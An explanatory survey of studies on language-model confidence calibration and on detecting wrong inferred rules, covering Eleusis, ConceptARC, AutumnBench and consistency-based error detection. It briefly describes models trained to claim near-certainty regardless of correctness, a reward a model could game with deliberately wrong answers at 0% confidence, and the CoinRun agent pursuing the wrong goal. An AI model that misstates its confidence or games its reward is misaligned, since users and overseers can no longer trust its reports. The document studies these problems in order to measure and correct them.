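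In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require two facts from different paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model's stated confidence should often have been low. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded only right answers. The last column averages results on six other question sets covering general knowledge, science and mathematics.

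| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| ordinary | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| rewarding calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Ordinary training reduced calibration error on the practised task from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was right more often. The trained model must have claimed near-certainty almost every time, since a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be 100% sure would have a calibration error and a Brier score of exactly 0.37. Users therefore could not use its confidence to judge which answers were right. On the other tasks, where its accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

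This fits the point that right-or-wrong rewards don't push stated confidence in any particular direction. Training never rewarded or punished the model's stated confidence, so nothing stopped it from saying 100%. Similarly, in the locked-chest puzzle, reinforcement learning turned hedging into firm choices because only winning earned a reward.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues' alternative adds a Brier penalty to the reward:

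reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01.

The first term is needed because a model rewarded for calibration alone could get a perfect score by giving answers certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, if the model's stated confidence equals its probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving its most probable answer and reporting its real confidence.

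Some proper scoring rules don't work here. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence of 30% would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn zero.

The new reward cut the calibration error on the practised task to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of this improvement did not require distinguishing between questions. If the model had given 62% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been about zero and its Brier score about 0.24, only slightly worse than the actual 0.21. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is clearer evidence that the model had learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones, and nearly all of that rise carried over to the other tasks.

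The new reward reduced calibration error more than instructions did. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 even without such an analysis. A separate model trained to predict whether the answers were right had an error of 0.07 on the practised task, but it was worse than the model trained with the new reward at separating right from wrong answers on the other tasks.

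Damani and colleagues acknowledge that errors on unfamiliar tasks remained high and that the model could still be very confident in several contradictory answers to one question. They tested a single small model, so it is unclear how much a leading model would gain. The method also needs training questions with known answers. A developer could generate any number of hidden-rule puzzles with known rules, but Damani and colleagues didn't try this.

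### Rating a rule on every turn

The card game Eleusis provides the most detailed evidence on confidence in newly inferred rules. Louapre wrote 26 secret rules, from "only red cards" to "rank must rise after a red card and fall after a black one". Each model played every rule three times with different shuffles, or 78 rounds in all. It held 12 cards and had up to 30 turns. Its score for a solved round was

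(31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong guesses

On every turn the model chose a card, rated its current hypothesis out of 10 and could make a formal guess. It could see all the accepted and rejected cards, but only the last three turns of its own reasoning.

Whenever the rating was 5 or more, the program checked the hypothesis by the simulation described earlier, even if the model hadn't formally guessed.

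Most models were badly overconfident. Hypotheses they rated at 80% were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best calibrated. Its ratings of 8 and 9 were slightly too low, an exception to the study's general statement that all the models were overconfident.

The 20% figure is easy to misread because the program counts turns instead of games. Suppose a model gives an 80% rating in five games. In four, it is right, guesses immediately and ends the game. In the fifth, it is wrong and repeats the rating for 16 turns. The model is right in four of the five games but on only four of the 20 turns, which is 20%.

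Something like this probably affected the results. The 12 models in the original study gave ratings of 5 or more on about 12 turns per round, and on average they eventually found the rule in about 72% of rounds. A good reasoner would still have lowered its rating as its hypotheses kept failing, but the per-turn figure doesn't mean four out of five confident final answers were wrong.

### Well calibrated but slow

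A guess in Eleusis is like an answer to a question with a penalty of 2, so the formula gives a threshold of 2/3, or 67%, as in the opening section.

GPT-5.2 Pro found the rule in 97% of rounds and made only 0.13 wrong guesses per round, but came fifth. After reaching the right rule, it waited an average of 4.6 turns before guessing. Without a penalty for guessing, its score would have risen by more than six points, the largest gain of any model. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average score of 17.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0, even though Opus was significantly overconfident.

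The 67% threshold may even be too high, since it assumes that the player would otherwise wait just one turn. If the player would wait *d* turns, a right guess now saves *d* points, and guessing pays when

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × 2, that is, when *p* > 2/(*d* + 2).

A player who expects to wait 4.6 turns should therefore guess at anything above about 30%. GPT-5.2 Pro could have afforded many more mistakes.

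Whether the model's caution is a fault depends on the stakes. In Eleusis, the penalty for waiting is high relative to the penalty for a wrong guess. For an agent about to delete files, a few more tests would usually be worth the delay.

Most of the other models guessed less readily than their ratings justified, often waiting for an 8 or a 9. This caution helped them because their ratings were too high. If a developer corrected only such a model's ratings and it kept waiting for an 8, it would guess too late.

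### Too many conditions

Louapre told the models that the rules were typically simple sentences. To measure how much the models overcomplicated the rules, he turned each hypothesis into code and divided its complexity by that of the true rule. The median ratio was 1.32 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.15 for GPT-OSS-20B, but close to 1 for most models. The models therefore didn't generally overcomplicate the rules, though individual hypotheses varied widely.

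Extra conditions may contribute to overconfidence, because a rule with several parts is right only if every part is. For example, a model might correctly infer that ranks come in pairs but add two conditions about suits. If the evidence justifies 90% confidence in the pairs and 70% in each suit condition, and the three conditions are independent, the whole rule has a 44% chance of being right. If the model rates the rule by its best-supported part, its stated confidence will be 90%. Louapre didn't test this, but asking for a separate confidence rating for each condition would be an easy way to check.

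His study also used only one prompt, so different instructions might have changed the ratings or the models' willingness to guess. It had no human players, so we can't tell whether people would have been better calibrated. Three rounds per rule is also a small sample. The study first appeared in February 2026 with 12 models, the number still given in the abstract. He later added GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, so the current table lists 15. It has no results for any of the leading models from autumn 2026.

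### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

The difficulty of a test affects how overconfident a model looks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and had them rate their confidence in their answers. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. But on the easier science and reading questions, nearly all the models were underconfident.

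The researchers built *LifeEval*, which gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real chance, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question.

| Margin | Average stated confidence | Real chance |
|---|---|---|
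| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were more confident on easier versions, but their confidence rose too little. Between the hardest and easiest versions, their real chance of success rose by 82 points and their confidence by only 46. Psychologists have found the same pattern, called the *hard-easy effect*, in people since the 1970s.

Michael and colleagues attribute the mismatch between confidence and accuracy to noise. If confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it will stay closer to the middle of the scale than accuracy does, so it will be too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high, even if the model is not overconfident in general.

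The effect was far weaker in the models trained to reason at length. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 53.4%, close to its actual chance of success of 53.8%, and its confidence closely tracked difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, had almost the same chance of success, but its average confidence was 79.8% and hardly varied with difficulty. Lowering all its ratings by 27 points would have corrected the average without making the ratings more informative.

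This matters for studies of hidden rules, because researchers choose rules that are hard enough to cause failures. A model with noisy confidence will look overconfident in such a study and might look underconfident on easier rules. In the Eleusis study, every model solved "only red cards" every time, while the original 12 models solved the hardest rule in only 8% of rounds. Louapre reports calibration for all the rules together, so his results don't show whether the models were underconfident on the easy ones.

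### Facts and rules

Overconfidence about facts and overconfidence about newly inferred rules may have different causes, since judging how well one remembers a birthday is different from judging whether another rule would also fit the evidence.

Overconfidence about rules and overconfidence about facts may be related. Right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess about a rule as much as a guess about a date. Training on reading questions with missing evidence also improved calibration on general knowledge and mathematics questions, so at least part of the skill carries over between different tasks.

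Kalai and colleagues' theory of pretraining, however, applies mainly to facts. They show that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because no pattern connects a person to a date. They expect far fewer errors on regular patterns such as grammar. A hidden card rule is a regular pattern, and models get it wrong for other reasons, such as failing to think of the alternatives.

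Models also rank differently on the two kinds of task. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a range they were 95% sure contained the true figure. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained it 42.6% of the time, and GPT-5.2's only 20.0%. In Eleusis, by contrast, GPT-5.2 was among the best calibrated models and Opus was clearly overconfident.

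If overconfidence were a single trait, a model that was more overconfident on one task should usually be more overconfident on the other. But the comparison included only two models, and the form of the question also differed. Giving a wide enough range may be a separate skill from rating one hypothesis. The Hobor team could bring most of the ranges close to 95% coverage by checking some answers and widening the remaining ranges accordingly, which suggests that the models consistently made their ranges too narrow.

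A fair test would give the same models factual questions and hidden rules of equal difficulty, and ask for their confidence in the same way on both. Researchers could then train a model to be calibrated on facts and see whether its confidence in rules also became better calibrated. Until someone does this, a model's guessing rate on factual questions is a poor guide to how much to trust its claim to have worked out a rule.

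## Right answers produced by wrong rules

A wrong rule can give the right answer, so a model's correct answers, like its stated confidence, can be a poor guide to whether it has found the right rule. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how well someone does on a test, from *competence*, the ability the tester wants to measure. In a rule puzzle, performance means giving the right output, and competence means having found the rule behind it.

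In a small grid puzzle, a wrong rule can produce the right answer. The input is a row of three coloured squares and the output is one square. Text versions of such puzzles label each colour with an arbitrary number.

| | Input | Right output | "The middle colour" | "The second-lowest number" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 2 5 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Example | 8 4 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test | 3 6 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
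| Changed test | 6 3 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The intended rule is "the middle colour", but a solver using either rule passes the ordinary test. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Sonnet 4 solved a real puzzle of this kind in much the same way. It listed the rarest colours, sorted them by number and returned the second lowest, which happened to be correct.

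### The rules behind the answers

That puzzle comes from ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid problems about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Beger's team gave them to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three models from 2025. Each model received the puzzles once as rows of numbers and once as images, and had to produce the output grid and state its rule in words.

People then sorted the rules into three classes. An *intended* rule uses the idea the designers had in mind, an *unintended* rule fits the examples in some other way, and a *wrong* rule doesn't fit the examples. Four of the researchers separately classified the same 192 rules, and any two agreed about 85% of the time. The human rules came from an earlier study, in which people saw the puzzles as images.

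The last four columns of the table divide up the right outputs only. The models could run Python code.

| Solver | Right outputs | Intended rule | Unintended | Wrong | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
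| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

With text, o3 produced slightly more right outputs than people did, but 27% of its right outputs came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% for people. The real gap may be smaller, because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's.

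Many of the models' unintended rules used the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzles. In one puzzle, o3 chose which of two colours to overwrite by comparing their numbers, because the out-of-place colour had the higher number in both examples. People saw images, so they had no numbers to compare. They might have used the same shortcuts if they had seen the text version, but Beger and colleagues say nobody has tested this. Other unintended rules didn't use these numbers. For example, Claude identified the bottom shape in an overlapping pile as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it.

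### Too high for text, too low for images

The next table covers all 480 problems, including those with wrong outputs. It compares how often each model gave the right output with how often it stated the intended rule.

| Model | Text: right output | Text: intended rule | Images: right output | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
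| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Judging only the text outputs would overrate o3 by 18 points. With images, it would underrate all three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro most of all. The models often described the right rule but then drew the wrong output because they misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused two colours.

Claude gave about 50 right outputs without an intended rule and about 60 wrong outputs with one. Its two text figures are close only because these opposite errors nearly cancel out. Accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to which rules a model has understood, even when it matches the model's overall competence.

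### Ten test inputs instead of one

If a wrong rule can pass one test by luck, one remedy is to test each rule several times. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConceptARC at Scale*, publishing 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test inputs, based on the same 16 concepts. They tested eight open-weight reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the outputs right. It solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

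If the model had solved either all ten inputs in a puzzle or none of them, it would have fully solved 63% of the puzzles. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have fully solved only 1%. The actual figure is between the two, as expected if the model often found a rule that worked for some inputs but not others.

Mistakes in applying the right rule could produce similar results, though. A model that has found the intended rule but draws each grid correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right in only 35% of puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues did not ask the models to state their rules, so their results can't separate wrong rules from mistakes in applying the right one. The study confirms that one right output is weak evidence that a model has found the rule, but it doesn't repeat the earlier classification of rules or test the leading commercial models.

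Mondorf's team also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles' examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test inputs in 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples it did so in 58%. The additional examples presumably ruled out many functions that had fitted the first three. A language model works out its rule without changing its parameters, so it may not gain as much from more examples.

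The study also suggests that models can detect more than surface features. Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations were more similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, than for puzzles that required different ones. This remained largely true when the comparison was limited to puzzles that looked alike. Mondorf's team has not shown that the model uses this structure to choose its answers.

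### One rule, five uses

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to do more with it than transform one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this with the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides the ordinary test, each model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five input-output pairs follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty example with limited changes
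- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The researchers also made 50 new puzzles that the models could not have seen in training. The table shows how often each model passed the ordinary test and how often it passed all five other tests.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, ordinary | ARC-AGI-1, all five | New puzzles, ordinary | New puzzles, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
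| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

Kimi scored lowest on the ordinary ARC-AGI-1 test but did about as well as Claude on all five uses, so the ordinary test ranks the models differently from a broader one.

Much of the drop comes from having to pass five times. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and retested the model on them. Five different tests revealed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when one kind of test was repeated five times. Except for Claude, which had a large thinking budget, the models ran at low reasoning effort, so the scores probably understate what they could do.

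*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict a rule they have correctly written as a program. From the paper's counts, models that had written a correct program still misjudged 7% of the pairs, and failed at 16% of the new examples and 10% of the backward problems. The paper also reports that a model's program and its answer in another test agreed only 21% of the time, but this covers only cases where the program was correct and the answer was wrong, so low agreement is expected.

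Each test took place in a separate conversation, so the model had to find the rule again every time. Some apparent contradictions may therefore come from the model reaching a different rule on another attempt. When the three models in the ConceptARC study attempted 48 problems three times each, their rules fell into the same class on all three attempts only 54% to 56% of the time.

### Questions about the environment itself

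Grid puzzles give the learner its examples. In a game, the learner collects its own evidence, and a high score can likewise hide a false theory, as the level of ka59 that Opus 4.7 won did. *AutumnBench* removes the score from the learning stage. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built it from 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plant growth and the strategy game Nim. The learner first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and may reset it at any time. It then faces one of three kinds of question:

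- **Prediction.** The learner watches a recording in which part of the grid becomes hidden, and chooses from six options what the hidden part contains at the end.
- **Change detection.** It plays a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, and has to identify the first moment at which the change shows. It gets partial credit for a late answer and nothing for one that is too early.
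- **Planning.** It has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resetting.

The five models in the original comparison scored between 16% and 28% overall. The researchers later added Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026.

| Model | Overall | Prediction | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
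| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |

About 20 people attempted each problem, and the human score of 90.2% is based on their 80th-percentile score, not a typical person's. Warrier and colleagues used this percentile to exclude people who made little effort. On an all-or-nothing problem, it gives full marks if about a quarter of the people succeeded.

Low scores also don't always mean that a model had the wrong rules. A program that had the true rules of every world still scored below the human score on all three kinds of question, partly because planning requires a long search. Conversely, some goals are easy to reach by accident. A program that acted at random reached the planning goal within 1,000 steps in 40% of attempts, more often than any of the original five models, though those models may have taken far fewer steps.

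The researchers attribute much of the gap to how the models explored and revised their beliefs. People used about an eighth of their actions to reset the world and another eighth to do nothing, while every model in the original comparison used less than 7% for both together. After a reset, people tended to replay much of what they had just done, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one change. The figures for doing nothing are not quite comparable, because the human version ran in real time. People saw what happened without any input whenever they paused, while a model had to choose to do nothing.

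One transcript shows why doing nothing can be informative. In a world with a single blue cell, Claude Sonnet 4 pressed the right arrow and saw the cell move left, then pressed the left arrow and saw it move right. It noted that the controls were reversed, and later that "up" and "down" also moved the cell left. Its notes don't mention using the "do nothing" action. In the test, it watched a recording in which the cell moved although nobody pressed anything. The model attributed this to gravity and then to an oscillation, but never revisited its claim about the arrow keys.

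Warrier's team reports that models often recognised that the test contradicted a rule from their exploration but still relied on that rule in their predictions. The team based this on reading the models' traces. This transcript is a mixed example because the model did suggest new patterns. The world was also partly random, which made any pattern harder to confirm.

Opus 4.6's score suggests that newer models do better, though it was still far below the human score. The model also scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, six months before another model reached 99.9%, so its AutumnBench result is weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

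### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of success under a wrong rule comes from 2022, when Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its ability to play but was pursuing the wrong goal.

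The rules "reach the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward on every training level. Moving the coin immediately distinguished between them, whereas adding more levels of the same kind or testing on new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have.

Because so many unintended rules used colour numbers, the ConceptARC team later replaced the numbers 0 to 9 in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", left the puzzles otherwise unchanged, and gave them to the language model GPT-5.2. On ARC-AGI-1, the model's accuracy in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%.

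Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has adapted too closely to the usual numbers. That is plausible, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Reassigning the numbers among the colours would be a cleaner test, because the input would look just as familiar but any rule based on the size of the numbers would fail.

Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026) test a learner's theory directly in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*. They built an agent for Atari-style games that stores its beliefs about each game as explicit rules. Their software saves the game at some point, carries out a short series of actions in the real game, and compares the result with what the agent's rules predict. The actions can include ones the agent would not have chosen. The researchers consider this stricter than checking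 the rules against past play, because a learner can always adjust its explanation to fit what has already happened.

### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

A model might find its answer one way and explain it another way. The ConceptARC team checked whether each stated rule described the grid the model had produced. It did in more than 90% of cases for every model, and in 98% for o3 with text.

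That check is weak when the output is right, because the intended and unintended rules may both fit the same grid. It is more informative when the output is wrong. For about 60 text problems, o3 gave a wrong output and an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Given how closely its rules matched its grids, most of these outputs probably matched the unintended rule. This is good evidence that the model was following that rule or a similar one, although it could have written the rule afterwards to describe the grid.

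A tester can change the inputs and observe what the learner does, rather than rely on its explanation. Langosco's agent could not explain anything, but testers could tell what it was pursuing from where it ran.

### Is an unintended rule an error?

The ConceptARC researchers do not call unintended rules incorrect. If such a rule always gave the right answer, it would be odd to call it a mistake just because people think about the puzzle differently.

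But many of these rules soon failed. On text problems, o3's output was right 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 95% and 54%. Harder puzzles may produce both more unintended rules and more slips, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

Whether a rule is wrong depends on which inputs the tester has in mind, as it did for the Eleusis player who concluded "red cards only". In one puzzle about containment, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched black background connected to the edge of the grid. That is close to a definition of being outside a closed shape, and a programmer might well write something similar. But the middle cell of a solid three-by-three magenta block touches no black, so the rule would leave it magenta even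 when the block is outside. The rule is therefore wrong if the puzzle can contain such blocks, but is just an unusual description of the right rule if every outside shape is thin.

The tester's rule can be too broad in the same way. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid contains a grey cell whose position determines the row's colour. One generator, a program that produces more examples of the puzzle, extends this rule to grids of any width by dividing each row into three regions. That extension fits the original examples, but a solver has little reason to guess it. When *PotARCin* tested the models' programs on examples from such broader generators, accuracy fell to about 3%, though most of those failures are better explained by the breadth of the generators than by faults in the models.

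### Making a test sensitive to wrong rules

The most useful test inputs are those on which plausible rules disagree. Suppose a wrong rule gives the right output for 80% of inputs. It will pass one random test 80% of the time, three tests 51% of the time and ten tests 11% of the time. A single input from the other 20% will expose it. If the wrong rule agrees with the true one on every input of the usual kind, as "go to the end" did, only a test under changed conditions will reveal it.

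To find such inputs, a tester needs some idea of which wrong rules a learner is likely to adopt. People's mistakes are a good source, because people often apply a rule that is nearly right. In *PotARCin*, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of human mistakes on the new puzzles as correct, but only 3% of outputs taken from another example of the same puzzle.

The change should leave everything else about the task as familiar and easy as before. Otherwise a drop in accuracy may only show that the task got harder, as with the punctuation symbols. It also helps to work out in advance which answer each wrong rule would give. Researchers can then distinguish an agent that runs to the empty end of a level, which reveals its rule, from one that falls into a pit, which shows only that it can't play the new level.

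A tester also needs to separate finding a rule from applying it. When the ConceptARC models had to state the rule as well as produce the output, their answers showed that they understood more from images than their grids suggested. Asking for a program separates the two more fully, because the tester can run it on as many inputs as necessary without the model having to draw each grid correctly.

None of these studies measured the models' confidence in their rules. The ConceptARC prompt required one rule, so o3 had to choose one even if it rated another almost as likely. To find out whether an unintended rule is a confident error, a tester could show the model an input for which the intended and unintended rules give different outputs, and ask how probable each output is.

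## Finding confident errors when few answers can be checked

A tester who knows the true rule can choose inputs that expose a wrong one. Often nobody knows the rule, and working out the right answer to even one case takes an expert's time. Suppose a model has inferred one rule for each of 200 undocumented spreadsheets, and an expert can check only 20 of the rules. Several methods can flag possible errors before the expert starts, but each misses a particular kind of error, which affects which 20 rules the expert should check.

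### Asking the same question again

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced *self-consistency*, a simple way to raise accuracy without known answers. The user prompts a model to reason step by step, samples several separate lines of reasoning, and takes the most common answer. Many systems now also use the level of agreement as a measure of confidence, treating an answer as safe if all ten samples agree and as a guess if only four do.

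Counting matches is easy when the answer is a number, but a model can word one rule in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring how much the meaning of the answers varies:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The researchers used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model judges this, so "add two each time" and "each number is two more than the last" should end up together.
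3. Find the share *p* of the answers in each group, and calculate −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. This is the *semantic entropy* in bits.

If seven of ten answers are "add two", two are "any increasing triple" and one is "the middle number is the average", the entropy is 1.16 bits. The entropy is zero if all ten are "add two".

The researchers tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2 and other models of its generation. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on exact wording.

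Ten answers of "any increasing triple" would also have an entropy of zero. The method therefore can't distinguish a model that always gives the true rule from one that always gives the same false rule. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and they acknowledge that it doesn't help with systematic ones.

### How many errors repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all meant the same as the original wrong answer. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones. The researchers also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46, slightly below chance, on the self-consistent ones.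 The low score was almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected those errors for not varying, while right answers sometimes do vary. It therefore matters less than how common such errors are.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. The table splits the results at a consistency score of 0.8.

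| Consistency | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were about six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, so checking consistency helps find errors. But the consistent group contained 90% of the answers and 60% of the errors. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. These 1,213 errors are not all separate mistakes, because the data contain about 29 observations per question and one persistent misconception could be counted many times.

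*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found agreement much less useful. It analysed 50 answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. The majority answers of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, were wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when at least 80% of its answers agreed, so selecting cases with high agreement hardly helped. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. The answers came from 53 course participants who wrote their own prompts, but Ding found the same overconfidence in a small rerun with one fixed prompt.

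Reasoning may make the remaining errors harder to catch by comparing a model's answers to the same problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model had reasoned. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average.

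### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's mistake. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) pools the answers of several models before calculating their entropy. If one model always gives one wrong answer and another always gives a different one, each model's answers have an entropy of zero, but the pooled answers have an entropy of one bit.

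In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers with each other and with other models' answers. They kept the total at ten samples by taking two answers from each of five small models instead of ten from one. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did.

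Checking one model's answers against another's works less well the more often the two make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But on the finance questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 items, compared with about 45 expected if their failures were independent. Some overlap is natural because a hard question is hard for both models. Many of the questions were also multiple-choice, which left few wrong answers to choose from. Hidden rules are more open-ended, but two models trained on similar text may still favour the same familiar rule, such as "add two", in which case the second model's answer wouldn't reveal the error.

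### Finding a case on which rival rules differ

A tester can collect several rules that fit the evidence besides the one the model prefers, find a case where the rules give different answers, and check that case next. If each rule is written as a short program, a computer can run them all on thousands of inputs and pick out the inputs on which their outputs differ most.

The table applies this to three rules that fit 2-4-6.

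| Next triple | Evens rising by two | Rising by two | Increasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1-3-5 | no | yes | yes |
| 1-2-9 | no | no | yes |
| 6-4-2 | no | no | no |

Checking 1-2-9 helps separate the three rules, which checking 8-10-12 can't do. If the answer for 1-2-9 is yes, only "increasing" remains. If it is no, checking 1-3-5 decides between the other two. Finding the right rule therefore takes at most two checks, and an average of 1.7 if the rules are equally likely.

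*Query by committee* is a method of *active learning*, in which the learner selects which examples people should label. The committee is a set of models that all fit the labels so far, and the learner selects the example on which their predictions disagree most.

The models in the committee need to have learned different rules, but independently trained models often learn the same one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give the example of training photos that show every cow on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could recognise the animal and another the background, and both would classify these photos perfectly. A single labelled photo of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right, but if every network learns the background, they will all agree on that photo, and disagreement can't be used to find it.

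Their method trains one network with several outputs, called *heads*. Each head must classify the labelled photos correctly. On unlabelled photos from the new setting, training also pushes the heads' predictions to be statistically independent of one another. It rewards independence rather than disagreement because a head could disagree with another by reversing all its predictions while still relying on the same feature. The tester then labels the photos the heads disagree on most and keeps the head that gets the most right.

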